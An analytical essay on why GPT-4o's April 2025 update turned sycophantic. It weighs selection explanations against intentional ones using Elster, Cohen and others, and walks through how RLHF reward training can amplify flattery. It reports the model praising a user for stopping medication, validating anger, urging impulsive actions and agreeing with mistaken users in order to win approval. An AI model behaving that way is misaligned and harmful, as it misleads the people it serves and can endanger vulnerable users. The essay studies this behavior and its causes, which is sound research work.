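# Explaining misaligned model behavior by selection rather than intention

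## A case of flattery nobody designed, and the ways to explain it

Sycophancy, or flattery, in a language model is the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when this makes the model's answers less accurate or its judgment less sound. It is a well-known example of misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that departs from what a system's developers or users want. It is awkward to explain because we usually explain a person's flattery by a motive, and a model may flatter without one. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained by a process that scores many answers and makes the kinds that score well more common. That process could produce a flatterer even if no engineer, no user and nothing in the model ever aimed at flattery. A selection explanation of this kind explains a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, by the effects that led some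 process to keep the trait or make it more common. Biologists explain the giraffe's neck this way, and social scientists have long argued over whether they can explain the traits of firms and governments in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company expected. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

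Users had complained from the start. CNN (2025) reported that when one user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and going on a "spiritual awakening journey", it replied, "I am so proud of you." Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT answered that this was a "clear choice" and not wrong. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by the BBC's Gerken, describes screenshots in which the chatbot praised a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who jokingly asked for an opinion on opening a "soggy cereal cafe". ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

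These are anecdotes, and people presumably post the worst screenshots, so they show what the update could produce but not how often. OpenAI did not dispute the general pattern, though. It wrote that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained that the update had introduced an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

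OpenAI hedged this account. The update also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the flattery once they were combined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that teams reviewed the update's components and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two versions are compatible. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the thumbs signal and measure how much flattery remained, and neither version includes that comparison.

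The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also flattered users. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. So a signal that arrived with the April update can explain at most why the flattery got worse in April. The flattery that was already there needs a different explanation, or the same kind of explanation applied to an earlier round of training.

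### How training shaped the answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. People often flatter each other in writing, so a base model can presumably produce flattery too, but it has no settled habit of flattering the person typing.

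Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into something like an assistant. OpenAI collects a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to imitate them. If those responses are a little too gracious, the model can learn to be too gracious at this stage, before users' thumbs-up ratings play any part in training.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot read and rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do the rating. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict the choice and express it as a score. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or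 RLHF. Lambert describes this kind of preference training as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify. Flattery is partly a matter of style, so this stage is an obvious place to look for its source.

OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The relative weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the total weight and the main signal has the rest, the correction wins by 0.7 of a point. If the thumbs signal has four tenths, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, even though the main signal's scores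 are the same. This is one way a new signal can weaken an old one, and it fits OpenAI's description, although the company has not published the weights it used.

The last relevant stage is A/B testing, which comes after training. A company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and how people use the chatbot. In April 2025 it had several finished candidates. The one staff called HH did best with users, and OpenAI released it despite the doubts of some of its own testers. Users' approval therefore affected the outcome twice, first as a score that changed the model during training and then as a reason to choose HH over the other candidates.

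### What counts as sycophancy

Some definitions of sycophancy already contain an explanation of it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written after the April episode, describes a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. That wording gives the model an aim, which is one of the things an investigator has to find out. A definition by behavior is safer. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of them necessary:

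1. The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, openly or by implication.
2. The answer shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift costs something in what they call epistemic integrity, for instance factual grounding, scrutiny of the user's premise or a correction that was due.

The reply about medication meets all three conditions. The user presented stopping as an achievement, the model adopted that view, and it left out a warning that any sensible adviser would have given. If the model had acknowledged the user's feelings and then advised a call to the doctor, the reply would not have met the third condition and would have been ordinary kindness.

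A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because it never learned the right one is making a plain error, not flattering the user, even if the user believes the same wrong date. To tell error from flattery, one can ask the question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses this test and analyzes only cases in which the model answers the neutral version correctly. It also treats agreeing with a false claim and praising the user as separate behaviors, a distinction that matters for GPT-4o because its users complained of both.

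A model that changes its answer isn't always being sycophantic. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models change an answer when someone suggests a different one. The suggestion was an improvement in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. Opus 5's lower rate partly reflects a general tendency to keep its original answer, not just resistance to flattery. Even when the prompt described the source of the suggestion as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5.

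Unlike questions of fact, much of what people ask a chatbot has no correct answer to check the reply against, so someone has to judge whether the reply was sound. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked for personal guidance. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

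### Three kinds of answer

Explanations of why GPT-4o flattered its users can be sorted using a division that the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) applied to technical change, between causal, intentional and functional explanation. Functional explanation is the older and broader term for explaining something by its effects, and it includes selection explanations. The labels are slightly misleading because all three kinds are causal in a broad sense, and Elster later wrote that all explanation is causal and that intentions can be causes. The University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar questions with replies by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, gives a more useful contrast. An intentional explanation cites the effects that somebody anticipated, while a functional explanation cites the effects that actually occurred. In Wright's example, market competition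 can spread a profitable practice among firms even if no manager adopted it to increase profit.

An ordinary causal explanation cites only the conditions that produce a behavior, not anyone's aims or the effects of the trait itself. Shapira and colleagues offer one. They found that models also follow false claims from sources other than the user, and follow an apparently credible source far more often than they follow the user. In their view, a model revises its answers based on whatever the prompt contains, which is generally useful, but it becomes sycophantic about facts when it gives the user's word more weight than it deserves. Perhaps GPT-4o endorsed bad ideas because the prompts presented them as good ones. This is a plausible explanation of how the behavior works from moment to moment. It is less useful for explaining the effusive praise, which no factual claim called for, and it does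 not explain why the April version flattered more than the previous one.

An intentional explanation needs an agent who wanted something, and there are three candidates. The first is the developer. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over a user's suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o specifically to hold sycophantic conversations and so keep users hooked. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has also said that ChatGPT's flattery was trained deliberately, because users react so badly to honest descriptions of their personality. However, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy at the time, and *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models keep to their developers' published rules, cites the April update as a case of a model breaking them. The rule is decent but not conclusive evidence against intent,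 since a company can discourage flattery on paper and still choose its releases by measures that favor it. The allegation also misses an important distinction, because OpenAI certainly intended its users to like the answers, but it doesn't follow that it intended the flattery that made users like them.

The people who gave feedback had intentions too. Someone who presses thumbs-up means to mark an answer as good and has no plan for how a chatbot should treat millions of strangers, but may well favor flattery without noticing. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who interacted with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and more likely to say they would use it again.

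That leaves the model. If it flattered to win approval, it must in some sense have had approval as a goal and chosen its words to get it. People usually assume this when they call someone a sycophant. Experiments can test whether it is true of the model, for instance by checking whether the flattery stops when the model can't win approval.

According to the selection explanation, some of GPT-4o's answers during training were more agreeable than others. Users had tended to approve of agreeable answers, so the reward signal tended to score them higher, and each update made them more common. The A/B test then favored a version in which they were very common. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the result. OpenAI's own explanation is roughly the same. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that this had likely amplified the shift.

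These answers exclude one another less than they seem to. Giving too much weight to the user's word could be exactly the habit that selection strengthened. A developer could see selection at work and let it run because the usage figures were good, in which case "nobody designed it" would be true and not much of a defense. So it is not enough to pick the most appealing of the three. An investigator has to take a series of questions in turn:

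1. What must be true for selection to explain the flattery, beyond the fact that users liked it?
2. By what steps did people's approval make flattering answers more common, and how strong was the effect at each step?
3. Could the flattery have come from somewhere else, such as the pretraining text or the example answers used in fine-tuning?
4. What did OpenAI's staff know before the release, and did they want what they got?
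5. Does the model itself aim at approval, or does it only repeat what earned approval in training?
6. If selection is the right explanation, how will the model behave in situations that nobody has tried yet?
7. Who is responsible for harm that followed from a trait nobody chose?

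## What an explanation by selection has to show

Users liked agreeable answers, and GPT-4o gave a lot of them, but the first fact doesn't by itself explain the second. A user has to read an answer before approving of it, so the approval can't have caused that answer. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for decades over explaining a thing by what it does. They argued mostly about hearts, rain ceremonies and the capitalist state, but their work establishes much of what an investigator would have to prove about GPT-4o.

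### How an effect can explain its cause

The problem of timing is easy to solve for a trait that recurs. The approval that one flattering answer wins can't explain that answer, but it can help explain why such answers are more common a month later. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) calls this circular causality, meaning that some effect of a thing at one time is responsible for its presence or shape at a later time. Evolution and teaching a child to say "please" both work this way.

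Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, raised a harder problem in the 1950s. Hempel held that we explain something by deriving it from general laws and particular facts. For the heart, the derivation would be that vertebrates need their blood to circulate, a heart would circulate it, and therefore vertebrates have hearts. This is a fallacy because something other than a heart might have moved the blood. The premises show only that vertebrates have something that circulates it. Hempel's contemporary Ernest Nagel repaired the logic by adding the premise that blood can't circulate without a heart. But artificial hearts circulate blood too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* notes. Nagel replied that the account was about actual living systems, not logical possibilities. This doesn't help much, because some living people have artificial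 hearts.

Flattery has functional equivalents. If a training process rewards answers that people like, we can expect a model that does something people like. It might explain things clearly, make jokes, write at length or tell users that they are brilliant. The reward doesn't by itself explain why the model came to flatter users. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that this difficulty remains even for accounts that appeal to a history of selection, because the function would have to explain why this trait is common rather than another that serves equally well.

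The objection limits a selection explanation but doesn't defeat it. As Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out, selection may explain why something spread or lasted, but it can't explain how the thing came to exist, so every such explanation assumes a source of variation. In GPT-4o's case, the variation is in the model's own output. Asked about a soggy cereal cafe, a model can write an enthusiastic answer or a skeptical one. Selection can explain why enthusiastic answers became more common relative to skeptical ones, but not why the model was able to write either kind. It also doesn't have to explain why the model flattered instead of joking, because training can reward both.

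Sociologists came to the subject by studying customs whose official purpose didn't explain them. Robert Merton distinguished a practice's manifest functions, the consequences that participants intend and recognize, from its latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognize. One of his examples was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremonies don't produce rain, so rain can't explain why they continue, but they do strengthen kinship ties, which may help the group survive. On OpenAI's account, the thumbs signal similarly had the manifest function of improving answers and the latent function of making them more flattering.

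A latent function is still only an effect, though. Even if the ceremonies hold the Hopi together, an explanation has to show how holding the group together leads to another ceremony next year.

### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster, whose division of explanations into causal, intentional and functional came up earlier, made this missing step the center of a general criticism. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), Elster allowed that an effect B on a group G explains a trait A, but only if all of the following hold:

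1. B is an effect of A.
2. B benefits G.
3. The people who produce A do not intend B.
4. The people in G do not recognize B, or at least do not recognize that A causes it.
5. B maintains A through a causal feedback loop that passes through G.

Elster complained that social scientists usually found a benefit and assumed, without showing it, that a feedback loop existed. He often criticized Marxist accounts of the state. If a law helps an individual capitalist, a Marxist can explain it by that capitalist's interest. If it restrains the individual, the Marxist can say it serves the capitalist class, and if it hurts the class, that it makes capitalism look legitimate. According to a student's summary in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation*, Elster thought this freedom to switch beneficiaries made the theory impossible to refute.

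Elster accepted functional explanations where something like natural selection supplies the feedback, as when competition drives unprofitable firms out of business. He objected to writers who borrowed the form of a Darwinian explanation but had no mechanism comparable to selection.

An exchange in the same seminar notes shows how easy it is to miss Elster's requirement. A student recalled a cereal advertisement that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better in school. The student called this a failed functional explanation, because social class turned out to account for the result. Erik Olin Wright, who taught the seminar, replied that it was not a functional explanation at all. Even if breakfast does improve grades, better grades are only an effect of breakfast. To use that effect to explain why children eat breakfast, one would have to show that doing well in school leads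 them to keep eating it.

### Cohen's defense

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history, thought Elster was asking for too much. Marx's theory depends on functional explanations, such as the claim that a society has its economic structure because that structure helps its productive powers grow. Cohen agreed that a thing's later effects can't explain it. He instead explained A by a fact that held beforehand, that A *would* lead to B if A came about.

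Cohen called a generalization built on such a fact a consequence law. It has the form "if (if A then B), then A", where the part in brackets describes a situation and the rest describes what tends to happen in situations like that. For flattery, the bracketed part would be "if a model agreed with its users more, they would approve of it more". The full law would be that wherever this is true, models come to agree with their users more. The bracketed part can be true before any model has flattered anyone, so the cause still comes before the effect.

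We can test such a law without knowing what makes it true. Cohen proposed looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances", meaning cases where the law's condition holds and the trait appears, and cases where the condition fails and the trait is absent. For example, we could compare models trained on people's approval with models trained only on problems that have checkable answers, where agreeing with a mistaken user earns no reward. If the first group flattered users regularly and the second seldom did, Cohen would count that as evidence that approval explains the flattery.

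In Cohen's example, a naturalist before Darwin could say correctly, and with good grounds, that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, without any idea of how the neck's usefulness had produced it. This is a fair point about knowledge in general. Doctors, for example, knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how.

Cohen did think that a full explanation would eventually include the how, and called this filling-in an elaboration. There are four kinds, and each makes something different of the claim that flattery is there because it wins approval:

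- **Purposive.** An agent sees that A would bring about B and produces A for that reason. Staff at OpenAI, or the model itself, wanted approval and used flattery to get it.
- **Darwinian.** Variants arise without regard to their usefulness, and the useful ones outlast the others. Some answers happened to be more flattering, scored higher and became more common.
- **Lamarckian.** An individual changes through its own activity and passes the change on, as the naturalist Lamarck thought giraffes had done by stretching. A model changes little by little as it is rewarded, and its developer builds the next version on the changed one.
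- **Self-deceptive.** A purpose is at work, but the agent hides it from itself. A company wants high usage figures and persuades itself that they measure helpfulness.

Feedback training is neither clearly Darwinian nor clearly Lamarckian. Answers vary and compete for a score, which is Darwinian, but a single model retains the change, and no population of models survives or dies out as a result. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa draw a distinction that fits better, between processes in which some variants get copied more than others and processes in which one individual retains some behaviors and loses others. They call the second kind reinforcement, give learning from feedback as their example, and count both kinds as ways for an effect to explain a trait. OpenAI's choice of the version called HH over its other candidates is closer to animal breeding.

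So even if Cohen is right that we can know that approval explains the flattery before we know how, an investigator of GPT-4o still has to find out how, because the remedy depends on it. Changing the reward scores would fix the flattery if a Darwinian process produced it, but would do little if managers wanted a flatterer and could get one by other means.

### Common causes and pre-emption

Elster had two objections to consequence laws, and both apply to flattery with some force.

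A consequence law can hold because of a common cause. Suppose people generally enjoy agreement. Then agreeing with them would win their approval, which satisfies the law's condition. But people who enjoy agreement also write many agreeable things to each other, and a model trained to predict their writing will learn to write them too. Flattery would then appear in just those models whose users reward it, as the law predicts, even if no rating had ever influenced a model. People's taste for agreement would cause both the flattery and the approval it wins.

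The other objection is pre-emption, in which one cause produces a result before another cause that would also have produced it. Suppose that the consequence law is true and that users' approval would eventually have made GPT-4o sycophantic, but the example answers used in fine-tuning had already done so. The law is true, its condition is met and GPT-4o has the trait, but approval did not produce it in this case.

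Cohen replied that all causal explanations face these difficulties, and that researchers deal with them by doing more tests. This works well for the problem of common causes, because researchers can hold the pretraining text fixed, vary the ratings and see whether flattery still follows. It works less well for pre-emption, because a case of pre-emption fits the law perfectly, so finding more cases that fit will not expose the mistake. The investigator has to find out, step by step, what happened in the training of this particular model, which is the evidence of mechanism that Elster wanted.

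Schwartz (1993, online 2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, also agreed partly with Cohen and partly with Elster. Schwartz defended functional explanation, as Cohen did, but argued that Cohen's reliance on laws could not give an adequate account of it. Elster had attacked functional explanation on the grounds that to explain something is to give the mechanism. Schwartz argued that this view of explanation supports functional explanation better than Cohen's does.

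Schwartz also rejected Elster's charge that functional explanations require collective beings with their own purposes, such as a capitalist class that plans and acts like a person. The feedback in GPT-4o's case illustrates why they don't. Millions of users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down for their own reasons, OpenAI combined the ratings into a score, and the score changed the model. The users didn't need to want anything as a group for this to happen.

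### A simpler causal test

Harold Kincaid, a philosopher of social science, reduced functional explanation to two causal claims, that A causes B and that A persists because it causes B. This drops both the unusual logical form of Cohen's laws and Elster's demands about who intends or recognizes what. In *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences* (1990), Kincaid conceded that much functionalism is bad science, but held that the problem is in how it is practiced, not in principle. He went further in a later chapter, *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science*, arguing that functional explanations are widespread in some of the best current social science.

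An explanation by selection has to show both that a behavior has a certain effect and that the behavior persists because of that effect. A strong correlation between flattery and approval supports the claim that flattery causes approval, but it leaves open whether flattery persists for that reason. Testing this requires breaking the link between flattery and approval and seeing what happens to the flattery.

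In an invented example, a model flatters mistaken users in 20 percent of its answers before feedback training and in 45 percent afterwards. The developer repeats the training from the same starting point, but adjusts the scores so that a flattering answer scores no higher than an honest correction of the same length and tone. Flattery then rises only to 30 percent. So 15 points of the original 25-point rise occurred because flattering answers scored higher. Something else about the training produced the other 10, and the initial 20 percent needs its own explanation. This kind of breakdown is more useful than a yes or a no, and it suits GPT-4o, whose late-March version already flattered people.

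Comparing a company's released models is a poor substitute for this experiment. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa explain why with the example of central heating. A good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, so someone who only reads the thermometer will see no connection between the furnace and the warmth of the room. A developer can hide the effect of user ratings in the same way. If staff reduce the weight on ratings whenever a model begins to flatter, the released models may all flatter about equally, and the ratings will appear to make no difference. To see the effect, someone has to change the weight for reasons unrelated to how much the model flatters.

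### Does anyone have to be in the dark?

Elster's third and fourth conditions limit functional explanation to effects that nobody intended and the beneficiaries did not recognize. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this "an enormous mistake" because, they argue, a recurrent social practice extremely rarely has consequences that nobody involved intends or notices. Many of the people in Merton's own study of political machines, the party organizations that traded favors for votes, knew very well what they were doing. Merton also uses "latent" for effects that are unintended, unrecognized, unanticipated, unofficial or just undisclosed, which are different things.

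They also argue that claiming a benefit is hidden from everyone makes a theory harder to refute, because denials by the people involved no longer count against it. They think this is how functional explanations got a reputation for resembling conspiracy theories.

The requirement also excludes cases that nearly everyone would want to include. Elster refused to count learning from feedback as a successful functional explanation, because he held that people who learn from rewards have to recognize that their behavior brings the rewards. That may be true of people, at least sometimes. But learning from feedback meets his standard better in a language model, because the training program raises the probability of answers that scored well whether or not anything in the model registers why.

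Elster has a point, because without the two conditions it is harder to tell a functional explanation from an intentional one. When a student in Wright's seminar brought up George W. Bush's re-election in 2004, Wright commented that Arthur Stinchcombe, a sociologist with a broad idea of functional explanation, would count an explanation by what Bush's policies did for various voters as functional. Elster would call the same explanation intentional, since the voters acted on effects that they expected. We should want to keep this distinction, but we can do so without the conditions by asking whether the expected effects or the actual ones explain the outcome. A manager may know that flattery pleases users, but the training process might have favored flattery just the same if the manager had never thought about it.

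Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa replace Elster's scheme with one that sorts functional arguments by the question they answer. The question is either "why is it there?", which concerns the thing's past, or "how does it work?", which concerns what the thing now contributes to something larger. Each kind divides in two, which gives the four forms of argument shown below with flattery as the example.

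| Form of argument | Question | Example for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| History of selection | Why is it there? | GPT-4o flattered more after April 2025 because a particular reward signal favored flattering answers |
| Isolated causal mechanism | Why is it there? | In a simplified mathematical model, any system trained on the approval of people who like agreement drifts towards agreement |
| Functional analysis | How does it work? | Flattery contributes to a product's capacity to bring people back |
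| Goal-directed process | How does it work? | The model adjusts what it says until it gets approval, and tries another way if one fails |

How a thing works now is only circumstantial evidence of how it got there, though people often conflate the two. Flattery may well bring people back to a product, and this would be worth knowing, but it could do so without having been selected for that effect, just as a knife can tighten a screw without having been made for it.

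Evidence against a selection explanation can be decisive. If a thing does not have an effect, it can't be there because it has that effect. Amulets don't ward off ghosts, so warding off ghosts can't explain why people keep making them. Similarly, if raters did not prefer flattering answers at all, the selection explanation for flattery would fail, and nobody would need to investigate the rest of the loop.

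### Flattery under Elster's conditions

Let A be GPT-4o's tendency to flatter, B the approval that flattery wins, and G the users who rate answers.

An explanation of flattery by selection has to show that the flattery itself won approval, rather than something that tends to accompany it, such as a warm tone or a longer answer. It also has to show that the approval came from the people whose approval counted in training. Some evidence suggests that flattery does win approval. OpenAI wrote that feedback from users can favor agreeable answers, and in experiments that Scientific American described, people were more willing to return to a sycophantic AI. The outcry after the release is not evidence against this, because the ratings that shaped the update came earlier and applied to single answers, and people can enjoy a compliment once but find it unbearable in every reply.

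It is much less clear who benefits. The user who announced that they had stopped taking medication presumably enjoyed the praise and may have been worse off for it. OpenAI gained usage in its tests, then had to withdraw the update. It is not obvious that a high score benefits a model. Elster's conditions require the beneficiaries to be the group that the feedback loop passes through, which suggests the users, who get a pleasant moment. But that benefit plays no part in the mechanism. The training process responded to the ratings, and it would have responded identically if people had pressed thumbs-up out of politeness. Bulldogs have flattened faces because people like them, as Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa observe, and the faces do nothing for the dogs' survival. A selection explanation requires only that the process rewards the effect, not that anyone benefits from it.

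Elster's condition on intention is that the people who produce the trait do not intend its *effect*. The effect here is approval, which OpenAI wanted whether or not it wanted the flattery. So if we count OpenAI as the producer, the case fails the condition, even if everything OpenAI says is true. If we count the model as the producer, the case meets the condition only if the model does not aim at approval, and whether it does is an open question. The ratings raised the scores of flattering answers whatever OpenAI or the model intended, so the condition is unnecessary.

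The case probably fails the condition on recognition as well. Some users noticed the flattery at once and complained about it, and most people have some idea of how flattery works. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts before the release. But recognition doesn't stop a feedback loop unless someone who has noticed also changes the ratings, the scores or the decision to release. What people knew matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, but an investigator can establish that selection took place without settling what they knew.

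The remaining part is the loop, which needs the most work. In OpenAI's account, users' ratings feed the reward signal, the signal shapes the model's answers, and users then rate the answers of the more agreeable model. Every step is plausible, but each also has to be strong. If users preferred agreement only slightly, or if the signal had little weight in the total reward, the loop would exist but explain almost nothing.

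OpenAI's decision to release HH, the candidate that did best with users, may also have selected for flattery. For that to be true, HH must have flattered users more than the candidates it beat, and won partly for that reason. OpenAI has not published a comparison of how much the candidates flattered users.

Elster's word "maintains" is slightly inaccurate here, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay the same after training ends until someone changes them. A released model therefore keeps flattering even without feedback, so the loop explains how the tendency became common but not why it persists after release. Whether the loop would bring flattery back if someone began to train it out is a separate question. The philosopher Philip Pettit would treat it as a question about the trait's resilience.

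### Why "good for engagement" is not yet an explanation

A popular explanation of GPT-4o's behavior is that flattery is good for engagement. People return to a chatbot that praises them, and companies want them to return. Both claims may be true, but like the breakfast study, they establish at most that something has an effect and that someone benefits from it.

This explanation gives us no reason to expect the behavior we got, because it would fit any behavior equally well, including the opposite. If ChatGPT had bluntly corrected its users, one could say that accuracy builds trust and trust is good for engagement. When OpenAI withdrew the update, one could say that it was protecting its reputation, which is also good for engagement. Elster found the same flaw in Marxist accounts of the state, where some beneficiary could always be found whatever the state did.

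To explain anything, the claim must include a path from engagement back to the model, and there are several candidates. If "engagement" means thumbs-up ratings, the path runs through the reward signal, which can change a model during a single round of training. If it means how often people use the product, the path runs through the A/B test and the choice between a few finished versions. It could also mean revenue, in which case companies with flattering chatbots might grow while their blunter competitors fail, as in Elster's example of competition between firms. That would take years, so it can't explain why GPT-4o was more flattering at the end of April than at the beginning.

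These paths lead to different predictions. If the path runs through the ratings, removing the thumbs signal should reduce new flattery. If it runs through the release decision, removing the signal would leave that source of flattery in place, and the company would also have to change how it chooses which model to release. Someone who says only that flattery is good for engagement can't tell which of these changes to try.

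### A checklist

An investigator who suspects that selection explains a trait can work through these questions:

1. **Trait.** What exactly does the model do, in which version, and is the question why it does so at all or why it does so more than before?
2. **Variation.** Did the model already produce answers both with and without the trait, so that there was something to select from?
3. **Effect.** Did answers with the trait win more approval because of the trait, from the people whose approval counted?
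4. **Loop.** By what steps did that approval make the trait more common, and how strong was each step?
5. **Rivals.** Could a common cause account for both the trait and the approval, or did something else produce the trait before approval had a chance to?
6. **Difference.** How much less of the trait would there be if it had won no extra approval?
7. **Awareness and aims.** Who knew about the trait or wanted it, and did their knowing or wanting change the outcome? The answer can add an intentional explanation to a selection explanation without refuting it.

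## Tracing how feedback training makes flattery more common

Users' approval can explain a model's flattery only if it affects the model strongly enough. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how strong this effect can be. They divide feedback training into two steps. In the first, people's comparisons of answers are turned into a reward. In the second, training shifts the model towards answers with a high reward. The second step can turn a slight preference, which raters might not notice they have, into a large change in behavior.

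### From comparisons to a reward gap

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns the results of one-on-one contests into scores. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater picks the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Conversely, if raters pick the first answer with probability P, its lead must be ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. If they pick it 55 times in 100, its lead is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change them.

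When a user's prompt states a mistaken belief, an answer can agree with the user or correct the mistake. A rater's choice between two agreeing answers may show which is better written, but only a mixed pair, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can show whether the rater prefers agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure the raters' bias by averaging, over all mixed pairs, the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. They prove that if people's choices fit the formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this bias equals the reward gap, which is how much higher the reward model scores agreeing answers than correcting ones on average.

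Counting how often raters prefer flattery can give the wrong sign for the reward gap, because the gap is an average of log-odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten of a model's agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60 times in 100. The remaining tenth are appalling, perhaps because they praise a user for stopping medication, and win once in 100. Agreement then wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the reward gap is about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly below correction on average.

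People's choices may not fit the formula, either. The paper constructs a four-answer case where no set of scores could reproduce the raters' choices. The mixed-pair bias there is +0.316, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.066. The maximum size of such errors depends on how badly the reward model predicts the mixed pairs, so a large bias among raters will produce a positive gap even in a mediocre reward model, but a small bias may not.

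The bias is a preference for responses that agree with the user, whatever the user's view. A rater who has it favors agreement both with a user who praises a policy and with one who condemns it, so a developer can't remove the bias by balancing the data between the two sides of a debate.

There is some evidence that raters have this bias. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues note that this held after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This is a correlation, but the controls make it harder to argue that raters were only rewarding better answers. The reason for the bias is less clear. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and believe they are picking the true answer.

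GPT-4o's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to single answers, not pairs, so the Bradley-Terry step doesn't describe that signal exactly. But if flattering answers get more thumbs-up ratings, a score that predicts those ratings will still be higher for them. The second step works the same way whatever the source of the score.

### From a reward gap to more flattery

In the second step, training raises the model's average reward but penalizes it for moving away from the starting model, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it stops the model from producing gibberish that earns high reward. A number called β sets the balance, with higher values giving the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

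This problem has an exact solution. The trained model's probability for each answer is the starting probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. In this idealized form, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already give.

It follows that for any trait one can measure in an answer, the average changes by

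Cov(trait, exp(βr)) / mean of exp(βr)

Both quantities are calculated across the starting model's answers. The covariance measures how much the trait and the weight vary together. Flattery becomes more common if flattering answers tend to have larger weights than other answers, and rarer if they tend to have smaller ones.

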